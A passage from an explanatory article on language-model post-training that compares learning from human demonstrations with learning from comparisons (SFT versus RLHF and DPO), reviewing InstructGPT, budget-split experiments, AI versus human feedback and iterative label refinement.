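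People preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to prompted GPT-3 71 per cent of the time. GPT-3 had learned from neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so these figures measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, whereas the 73.4 per cent measures only what RLHF added to SFT. The paper's most famous result, that people preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, also measures the combined effect.

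It also isn't safe to use such figures to compare two models through their results against a third. When labellers compared models more directly, the SFT model came out ahead of the prompted GPT-3. InstructGPT's win rates against those two models are nearly equal, which on its own might suggest that a good prompt was worth as much as 12,725 demonstrations.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which pair instructions with answers from academic datasets. The FLAN model won only 29.8 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8 per cent. The contractors' demonstrations were far fewer but much closer to what customers asked for. The academic collections are mostly tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended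 writing or ideas.

### Where the SFT model did better

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced that InstructGPT had become the default model in the API, reports that it made up facts less often than GPT-3. The SFT model made them up even less often, as the reader of Goldberg's post pointed out. On tasks that supply the facts in the prompt, OpenAI found made-up information in 41.4 per cent of GPT-3's responses, 17.2 per cent of InstructGPT's and 7.8 per cent of the SFT model's. The InstructGPT paper gives a rate of 21 per cent for InstructGPT.

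Length may explain part of the difference. Labellers marked each response as a whole, so a longer response had more chances to contain something made up. If every sentence had a 7.8 per cent chance of containing something made up, responses of about 2.3 sentences would do so 17.2 per cent of the time. This explanation is plausible because the SFT model had learned from very short answers, but it remains a guess.

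The results were different on questions that the model had to answer from memory. The next table gives the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and on three standard language benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, told to decline unless certain: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
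| TruthfulQA, told to decline unless certain: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need some arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers far more often than the SFT model. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, 85 per cent of the SFT model's answers were true but only 21 per cent were also informative, evidently because it said very little. Other models were trained to mark the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this automatic marking overstated the gains from PPO.

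When labellers rated how the models continued offensive text, they found the SFT model's continuations the least toxic but also the least plausible, and ranked them last. The researchers suspected that the SFT model was producing very short or broken responses. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including those that asked for biased and offensive language. Given such prompts, its automatic toxicity score was 0.40, against 0.26 for the SFT model and 0.29 for GPT-3.

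InstructGPT continued to train on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, which raised its benchmark scores. Without that text, PPO reduced the translation score to 24.2 and the SQuAD score to 43.7, both well below the SFT model's scores. Adding the text made little difference to labellers' preferences. Such losses may not be inevitable, since Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its RLHF training improved results on almost all language benchmarks.

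### Constraints, false premises and hedging

If comparisons give finer control, InstructGPT should be better at following specific requirements, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues report that it met explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. Their written claim does not cover the SFT model, so it is weak evidence about what the comparisons added. They also noticed that InstructGPT struggled with prompts that contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

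InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises, which would have given annotators few chances to reject an answer that accepted one.

When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. The researchers suspect that this hedging came from the comparisons. They had told labellers to reward humility, so labellers may have tended to choose answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score such answers highly.

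### Recognising good answers

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared the two kinds of training more evenly. For each dataset of paired good and bad responses, they trained one model to imitate the good responses and another, a preference model, to score the good response in each pair above the bad one. They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

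Preference models did much better than imitation on three tasks that involved degrees of quality: choosing the better summary in Stiennon and colleagues' data, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and choosing the more pleasant of two situations. Their advantage on these tasks tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally well on six other tasks that had right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a piece of code passed its tests or whether an action was morally acceptable.

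Askell and colleagues' explanation is that imitation cannot make good use of ranked data. A model can be trained to copy just the best responses, which leaves little to learn from, or to copy many responses that are merely better than some other. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. Copying the preferred response in each pair means training on B as well as A, even though people preferred A to B, whereas a preference model can learn the whole order.

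An even simpler explanation applies to some of the right-or-wrong tasks, where the only possible answers are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Training on a demonstration of the right answer raises its probability and lowers that of the wrong answer by the same amount, so a comparison adds nothing.

That doesn't explain the result on code, where a program can go wrong in countless ways. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions, had their models write new versions and ran the tests to see which worked. They note that their models had already seen a great deal of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. Another team, using thousands of times less data, had found a clear benefit from training a model to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. Whether comparisons beat imitation may therefore depend partly on what the base model already knows, as well as on whether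 the task has degrees of quality.

The more serious limitation is that none of these tests had a model write a response for a person to judge. Askell and colleagues used the imitation model as a judge by checking whether it gave the good response a higher average probability per token. Imitation doesn't train a model to judge responses. In the earlier Reddit project, when labellers compared two summaries by the larger RLHF model, the probabilities from a supervised model matched their choices no more often than chance, while the reward model matched 62 per cent of them.

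Askell and colleagues expected better preference models to lead to better policies. This is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it. It is not safe to assume, because Razin and colleagues' model recognised Hamiltonian cycles but produced none.

### Extra labels and familiar judges

In both OpenAI projects, the RLHF model was built with everything used for the SFT model plus a large number of extra human labels. The kind and quantity of labels changed together, which researchers call a confound, so the better results could come from either or both. For InstructGPT, the extra labels also came with prompts that were more like the test prompts. Training the largest InstructGPT model also took about twelve times as much computing as training the largest SFT model, though both took only a small fraction of what GPT-3's original training had needed.

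A fairer test would have had the contractors who ranked responses to 33,207 prompts spend the same number of hours writing answers to customers' prompts instead. Ouyang and colleagues did not include this baseline, so a developer can't use the 73.4 per cent figure to decide whether to spend more labelling hours on demonstrations or comparisons.

The choice of judges is a second problem, and it is worse in the Reddit study. The people who judged the summaries belonged to the team that had supplied the comparisons, and they shared its idea of a good summary. The RLHF models had learned from that team's choices, while the supervised models had learned only from Reddit users, who had never seen the team's instructions and were writing for other readers. Learning what the judges want is the purpose of the training, but demonstrations written by the same team would have taught the supervised models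 some of the same preferences.

InstructGPT's labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked responses, so the supervised and reinforcement learning models both learned from them. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited labellers who had produced no training data, and their preferences were similar to those of the original group. The new labellers came from the same companies but had not taken the same screening test.

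Another check divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4 per cent of the time, and of labellers in the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time. About seven-eighths of their improvement over random guessing therefore carried over to the other labellers. This suggests that the reward models depended little on individual labellers' quirks, though it is weaker evidence about the influence of tastes that the whole pool of contractors shared.

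Judges can also miss real differences. When Askell and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare assistants of different sizes, the scores rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed from 13 billion to 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the result on the brief instructions and the crowdworkers' incentive to finish quickly.

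An overall preference can hide a specific fault even when the judges notice it. InstructGPT won nearly three-quarters of its comparisons with the SFT model, but it made up information roughly twice as often on tasks where the facts were in the prompt. Only about 12 per cent of the test prompts were of that kind, so the fault could have little effect on the overall win rate.

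## Experiments that split a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A fairer test than OpenAI's fixes the total number of labels, so each comparison replaces a demonstration. Raghavendra and colleagues did this in more than a thousand training runs. They trained base models on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully, following explicit instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget going to demonstrations and the rest to comparisons. When a quarter of a 10,000-example budget went to demonstrations, the model went through SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then DPO on 7,500 comparisons.

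The main runs used two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which have eight and seven billion parameters. Measuring the budget by number of examples assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, but the researchers later relaxed this assumption.

### Small budgets and large ones

Below about 1,000 examples, the models trained only on demonstrations did best. With larger budgets, moving more of the budget to comparisons generally worked better, as long as some demonstrations remained. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, another way of training directly on preference data, produced a similar pattern. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

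On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, with a quarter of them used for SFT, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

| Budget | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, a quarter for SFT | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 examples, three quarters for SFT | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The larger dataset had 13,750 more demonstrations and 1,250 more comparisons, and the additions made no noticeable difference. Because it had more of both, this result doesn't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations. Perhaps more SFT helped little on these tasks after the first few thousand demonstrations, or a long SFT stage may make a model respond less well to the training that follows.

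*SPEAR* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Researchers trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics, using part of the data for SFT on a stronger model's solutions and the rest for reinforcement learning. They raised the SFT share in steps of ten per cent, and the final model was best at 30 per cent. They suspect that further SFT made the model's attempts too alike for reinforcement learning to find better ones. A developer can't easily tell in advance which share will work best. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the model that scores best after SFT is typically not the one that scores best after reinforcement learning.

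Few of the demonstrations in these experiments resemble what a developer would get by hiring writers. For helpfulness, Raghavendra and colleagues used the highest-scoring responses from a collection that annotators had already rated, so these demonstrations also contained some information about preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the mathematics solutions. The summarisation task comes closest to comparing human writing with human judgement, but its demonstrations were summaries that Reddit posters had written of their own posts. These experiments therefore do not supply the baseline that was missing in 2020, in which skilled labellers spend the same hours writing.

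### Why comparisons alone failed at mathematics

When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the base model, the smaller Llama models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8B model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but only after many comparisons, and it improved only modestly in mathematics. Demonstrations alone steadily improved models of every size.

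The researchers then held the budget at 10,000 examples and tried 1,000 demonstrations, 100 demonstrations and none. Giving up to a tenth of the budget to SFT improved mathematics results by 15 to 20 per cent. Instruction following also improved, but more gradually.

The researchers read answers to 50 randomly chosen test problems to find out what the demonstrations had changed. They noted whether each answer was correct, whether it contained any step-by-step working and whether it followed the exact layout specified in the prompt. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, despite the instruction to show numbered steps. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it showed its working more often, but it did not keep to the layout and was not much more accurate. After 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 comparisons, it was far better at keeping to the layout and far more accurate.

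The answer lengths show the same difference. Solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters. The base model's answers averaged 289, and training on comparisons alone raised the average to 568, often with rambling. The model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons averaged 446.

In one problem, two pairs of high heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 and showed no working. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons wrote numbered lines, introduced an unknown $x$ and then repeated the same meaningless sum. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations alone set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding it. The model trained on both kinds of data got the right answer.

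Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the base model's usual output and the desired style. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, and the reference model rarely wrote out its steps. A little SFT moves the reference model close enough to the desired style for the comparisons to work. To test this explanation, they lowered $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, and ran DPO on the base model again with 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Accuracy in mathematics rose slightly.

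The rise is in the expected direction but small. If the penalty were the main obstacle, loosening it should have helped much more.

Another possible reason for the failure is that both responses in a typical pair were probably set out in steps. The researchers sampled them from a Llama model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, so the usual cause of a cold start, a shortage of good responses to compare, can't explain the result. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, so it would have done little to teach a layout that they shared. It could teach the base model to favor one worked solution over another without making it write worked solutions.

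The sampling model was trained on 1,000 demonstrations that do not count towards the budget of the comparisons-only run, so that run failed even with some help from demonstrations. The pairs also closely matched what a model would write after SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, which probably made the 10 per cent split look better than it would have with pairs from another source.

The cold start also occurs outside DPO. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and on-policy reinforcement learning to train a model that predicts what proteins do. They used an automatic reward instead of human comparisons. The scores below run from zero to one and penalise both missed and false predictions.

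| Share of examples used for SFT | Species like those in training | New species |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Here too, a small share of demonstrations was best, and every mixture tested beat both SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone. SFT alone did much worse than reinforcement learning alone, the reverse of the result for DPO in school mathematics. Which of the two extremes is worse evidently depends on the task and the training method.

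The SFT stage can also be too short. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) started reinforcement learning from models that had completed different fractions of their SFT. After 21 per cent of the SFT steps, the reward stayed at zero throughout reinforcement learning. After 43 per cent, two of the three kinds of model tested began to improve. Beyond the necessary minimum, more SFT may add very little. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used SFT to prepare a small model to learn from a stronger model's feedback on the small model's output. Tripling the shortest SFT stage raised the best accuracy from 30.9 to 35.1 per cent, but then more than quadrupling that length raised it only to 35.2 per cent.

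### How precise the split has to be

A developer who can't find the best split may be content with a good one. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, measured how much room there is for error. Let $r$ be the share of the budget that goes to SFT and $P(r)$ the trained model's performance. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

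$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r') \,\Big\},$$

which contains every split that keeps at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the best performance.

Suppose a model gets 48, 66, 70, 64 and 61 per cent of its answers right when SFT receives 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the budget. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, a split must reach 90 per cent of the best accuracy, which is 63 per cent. The splits with 25, 50 and 75 per cent for SFT meet this threshold, so the region covers half of the range from 0 to 100. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the threshold is 66.5 per cent, and only the even split meets it.

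Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks and five splits as Raghavendra and colleagues, with three model families and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They based their main results on budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because the ranking of the splits often changed between smaller budgets. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the near-optimal region usually covered 55 to 75 per cent of the possible splits.

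That is reassuring, but the tolerance is generous enough to allow a fall in accuracy from 70 to 63 per cent, which many developers would pay a lot to avoid. On one task, the region may also be wide because training achieved little. Qwen2.5 7B's helpfulness score was about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 after training on a large budget, so no split could fall far behind the others.

Another problem with the helpfulness results is that they are reward model scores, which normally have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every score would turn 2.0 and 2.3 into 12.0 and 12.3, shrinking the gap from 13 per cent to 2 per cent. A percentage tolerance therefore has no clear meaning for these scores, though it does for the share of problems a model solves.

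The region is not always in the middle, either. Wang and colleagues checked how often an even split came within 5 per cent of the best performance for three combinations of model family and task. It did so 20 per cent of the time for Llama models on helpfulness, 40 per cent for Llama on instruction following and 60 per cent for Qwen2.5 on instruction following. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, those figures rose to 70, 70 and 100 per cent.

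### Using a small model to choose the split

Wang and colleagues suggest finding the region with a small model, then training a larger model using the split at its middle. They tested this on models with one to eight billion parameters. The split that the small model recommended came within 5 per cent of the larger model's best performance in 94.3 per cent of cases, and within 10 per cent in 97.1 per cent. Training a one-billion-parameter model on all five splits took about 100 minutes of GPU time, the same as one run of the eight-billion-parameter model, and cost about two dollars.

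This calculation leaves out the labels, which are the expensive part. The five trial runs include one with only demonstrations and one with only comparisons, both at the full budget. To test the splits for a budget of 10,000 labels, a developer would therefore need 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, twice as many labels as the budget allows. A trial with fewer labels might give the wrong split, because the best split changes with the size of the budget and Wang and colleagues compared models only at the same budget. Their method is most useful to someone who already has plenty of similar data or can generate it cheaply with an AI model.

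They also found that the near-optimal region generally widens as models get larger. Part of this widening arises because the region is defined relative to each model's best accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show that the split matters less for large models. Suppose a small model's best accuracy is 20 per cent and a large model's is 80, and that the worst split lowers each by five points. With a 10 per cent tolerance, a split is near-optimal if it lowers the small model's accuracy by no more than two points, or the large model's by no more than eight. Every split is then near-optimal for the large model and few are for the small one, even though the worst split lowers both accuracies by the same number of points.

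To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The near-optimal region still widened with size for the Qwen models. For the Llama models, the effect was weaker, and in mathematics the region narrowed with size, leaving only one near-optimal split at eight billion parameters. They therefore do not claim that larger models are less sensitive to the split. Their case for using a small model as a guide is stronger, because even with the fixed margin, near-optimal regions carried over to larger models more reliably than the single best split did in three of the four settings.

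### What $10,000 would buy

Demonstrations and comparisons rarely cost the same, so Raghavendra and colleagues also worked out how different prices would affect their results for mathematics and instruction following. They considered prices for a demonstration ranging from ten times the price of a comparison to one fifth of it. At most of these prices, it was still best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

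Suppose a developer has $10,000 and pays $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, prices roughly estimated from simpler kinds of annotation. Spending a quarter of the money on SFT buys 2,500 demonstrations, and the remaining $7,500 buys about 11,200 comparisons, so demonstrations make up 18 per cent of the examples. To raise their share to a quarter, as in the main experiments, the developer would have to spend a third of the money on about 3,300 demonstrations and the rest on about 10,000 comparisons.

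The next table keeps the share of money for demonstrations at a quarter and changes the prices.

| Price of a demonstration | Price of a comparison | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.67 | 2,500 | 11,200 |
| $0.50 | $0.67 | 5,000 | 11,200 |
| $5.00 | $0.67 | 500 | 11,200 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| $100.00 | $16.67 | 25 | 450 |

Buying only 500 demonstrations at five dollars each may be too few. In the mathematics experiment, 1,000 demonstrations were enough to prepare the model for 9,000 comparisons. If that is a reasonable minimum, the developer should spend half the money on 1,000 demonstrations and the rest on about 7,500 comparisons. Deciding how many demonstrations the model needs may be more sensible than choosing a percentage of the budget to spend on them.

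Two dollars per comparison could pay three annotators to judge each pair, or one annotator to spend several minutes on two long answers. At that price, the budget still buys enough labels for a mix of demonstrations and comparisons to make sense.

The last row uses the earlier example of a chemist who charges $100 an hour, so the whole budget buys only 475 labels. In the experiments, models trained on so few examples did best with SFT alone, so the chemist might do better to write 100 answers and compare none. But those experiments did not use expert answers, and the threshold of 1,000 examples may be different for expert answers.

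Wang and colleagues found that the near-optimal region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. When a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a demonstration, the region almost disappeared. For Llama models in mathematics, it shrank to a single split at one billion parameters and covered only a quarter of the range at eight billion, even with a tolerance of 10 per cent. They measured this budget in GPU time, since DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, but the calculation is the same for money. This suggests that the choice of split needs the most care where judging is slow, as it can be for long programs or specialist claims.

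### Buying comparisons from people or from AI models

AI-generated comparisons cost much less than human ones, and Banerjee and colleagues tested the two on equal budgets. One model wrote a prompt and two responses, and a second model chose between the responses by a majority of 32 votes. Each AI-generated comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, against an estimated $1.30 for a human comparison. For helpfulness, $200 bought 153 human comparisons or about 19,600 AI-generated ones.

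The researchers trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. Those trained on AI-generated comparisons reached high win rates for $200 to $400 and then stopped improving or got worse. For instance, the helpfulness win rate of Olmo-3-7B fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent when spending rose to $1,000. Human comparisons were never better than AI-generated ones at budgets of up to $1,000.

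A budget of $13,000 bought 10,000 human comparisons. With these, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than they had with any amount of AI-generated data. None did on summarisation, where Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59 per cent with human comparisons and 72 per cent with AI-generated ones. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally worked less well than using the better source alone.

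A small amount of human data can also make a model worse. Qwen2.5 7B could already summarise fairly well before it was trained on any human data, and its win rate at summarising fell by half before recovering.

| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
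| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

About 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, were needed to bring the model back to its starting performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models could hardly summarise before training, so they had little ability to damage.

None of this settles whether to buy demonstrations or comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues trained the SFT stage on the preferred response from each comparison, so SFT and DPO learned from the same labels and nobody paid for separate demonstrations. For the same reason, the fall in Qwen's win rate doesn't show which stage caused it.

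However, prices matter for the split. If a human demonstration costs a dollar and an AI-generated comparison costs a cent, the price ratio is 100 to 1, ten times the most extreme ratio that Raghavendra and colleagues or Wang and colleagues considered. If AI-generated comparisons stop helping after the first few hundred dollars, most of a $10,000 budget would be left for demonstrations, a split that these studies did not test.

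The evaluation may also have favoured the AI-generated data, because an AI model judged the final responses and its preferences could resemble those of the AI model that labelled the training data. OpenAI's labellers may similarly have favoured models trained on their own choices. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 pairs of responses for each task and agreed with it 66 to 78 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The judge is therefore roughly as reliable as a person, but a hundred pairs are too few to rule out a modest bias.

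The source of the human comparisons also made a large difference. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, training on a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments left all three models below their untrained starting point on helpfulness. The price per comparison is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know how people made the comparisons.

### What could shift the best split

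All these experiments used fairly small models, of at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may need fewer demonstrations, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that the cold start was less severe in the larger models they tested, at least for summarising and following instructions. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also predicts that better initial training raises the optimal share of the budget for reinforcement learning. But it predicts that a larger budget for fine-tuning favours SFT, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger budgets favoured comparisons. These results need not conflict, because the analytical model divides computing time instead of labels.

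Low-rank adaptation may have affected the results in the other direction. This technique freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. All three studies of annotation budgets used it to keep hundreds of training runs affordable. In their work on biology, Fesser and colleagues found that SFT benefited from raising the rank from 16 to 64 or 256, while reinforcement learning gained little from a rank above 16. Raghavendra and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used a rank of 32 for both stages. If SFT on ordinary text also benefits from a higher rank, their experiments underestimate how much demonstrations can improve a model.

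These experiments probably underestimate the value of comparisons too, because most of the training was off-policy, often on pairs written by other models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO often works better in several rounds, with the updated model writing new responses for each round. Swamy and colleagues found that training with a reward model can also produce better results than DPO from the same human comparisons. A developer using either method might want to spend more on comparisons than these experiments suggest.

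Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with an on-policy method, group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the rest. The general pattern was the same, though the results fluctuated more. However, the scores came from automatic checks and existing reward models, so these runs don't show how many new human comparisons a developer should buy.

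A program can check whether a mathematics answer is correct or a response follows an explicit instruction, but the quality of a summary or of general advice depends more on human taste. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both, while Wang and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L and helpfulness with a reward model. Neither study had people judge the results on these tasks.

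## Experiments that separate the kind of data from the training method

RLHF usually differs from SFT in both the kind of data and the training method. People judge responses instead of writing them, and the model learns from a reward instead of imitating text. A developer can make either change alone, by inferring a reward from demonstrations or by using comparisons to choose what the model should imitate.

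| Kind of data | Training by imitation | Training on a reward, explicit or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Inverse reinforcement learning; DITTO |
| Comparisons or scores | Rejection fine-tuning; iterative label refinement | RLHF and DPO, with human or AI feedback; group relative policy optimisation |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, and DITTO does this with a handful of examples from one person. In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts each prompt and learns to imitate the attempts that scored well. Iterative label refinement starts from demonstrations, uses comparisons to replace the bad ones and then repeats SFT.

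A fair test also has to control for quality, since the demonstrations may come from a weaker source than the comparisons.

### Better demonstrations in place of AI feedback

Many developers of open models have replaced human annotators with AI models in both stages of training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed that the demonstrations usually came from GPT-3.5 and the comparisons from GPT-4, a stronger model. The two stages therefore differed in the strength of the model that produced the data as well as in the kind of data.

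All the training runs used the same prompts, drawn from about 46,000 single-turn exchanges in ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The two-stage runs fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair. The one-stage runs fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 805 new instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

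GPT-4's feedback could raise the win rate of a model that had imitated GPT-3.5 by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But simply imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, training on the comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude's answers and feedback.

The clearest figures are for Mistral 7B, starting from a version that had imitated GPT-3.5.

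| Change in training | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|
| Add PPO with GPT-4's comparisons | At most 3.4 points |
| Add DPO with GPT-4's comparisons | 14.4 points |
| Imitate GPT-4's answers instead | About 20 points |

The PPO figure may be low because the researchers had little computing power for those runs. In other respects the test favoured feedback, because GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the final answers using the same instructions.

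Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers gives a better policy than learning from 500,000 comparisons of the student's answers, even though the comparisons follow the true ranking. The student has a cold-start problem because it hardly ever produces an excellent answer. If its samples included answers above the teacher's usual level, training on comparisons could outperform imitation.

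This experiment is close to an AI version of the baseline missing from OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries, because the same AI model writes the demonstrations and acts as the judge. In this setup, most of the apparent benefit of the second stage disappears.

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT would also be enough with human data. People who write many answers may lack the incentive or knowledge to make them detailed, yet still prefer detailed answers when they judge. Human comparisons can then convey a higher standard than human demonstrations. The costs may differ too, because a language model must process both answers to compare them, which can cost more than generating one.

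### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Stronger demonstrations are not always available. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable.

In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for an unreliable annotator. The researchers trained it on correct answers to half of a dataset, and it then wrote flawed demonstrations for the other half. A classifier built from the same small model supplied flawed comparisons. The models that learned from this data were larger, with 7 or 70 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 7 billion for the annotator. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

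SFT remained partly effective, as the larger models did better than the small ones they had imitated but much worse than the same models trained on correct answers. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. In mathematics, DPO improved the model when the researchers replaced the judge with one that had the correct answers, so unreliable comparisons were at least part of the problem.

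The KL penalty made these errors hard to correct. A small $\beta$ worked best when the comparisons were reliable, because it let the model move away from mistakes it had learned during SFT. With unreliable comparisons, a small $\beta$ led to over-optimisation and a large one kept the model close to those mistakes.

Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round of iterative label refinement has five steps:

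1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, starting with the judge's most confident choices and changing at most 15 per cent of the dataset.
5. Train a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

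The split matters because a model trained on a wrong answer is likely to repeat it. Starting again from the base model also prevents the new model from inheriting the previous one's errors.

In mathematics, with the 2-billion-parameter annotator and a 7-billion-parameter learner, the two methods moved apart over four rounds.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
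| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The advantage is modest, and each round of refinement takes three fine-tuning runs. But the advantage also appeared in the other tasks and with the larger learner.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but this is true only if the new answers are right at least as often as the ones they might replace. Take 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is right. If the new answer is right in 600 of them, a judge with 70 per cent accuracy fixes 420 errors and introduces 120. If the new answer is right in only 400, the same judge fixes 280 errors and introduces 180, and a judge with 55 per cent accuracy would make the data worse. The judge is still necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced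 demonstrations without comparing them with the new answers.

They then repeated the experiment with hurried online workers, who spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison. They trained Llama 3 70B on this data in two rounds, with 1,000 comparisons per round for each method.

Here DPO did help. With a weak penalty the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a strong penalty it improved slowly. Label refinement still worked better than DPO, although it replaced at most 100 demonstrations in each round. In one of the replaced demonstrations, a worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps.

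The results most resembled the simulation with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Even under time pressure, people could apparently judge simple answers better than write them. Length may account for some of the improvement, since the workers' answers were generally short and GPT-4o judged the results. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, so RLHF with a separate reward model might work better with unreliable comparisons.

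### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

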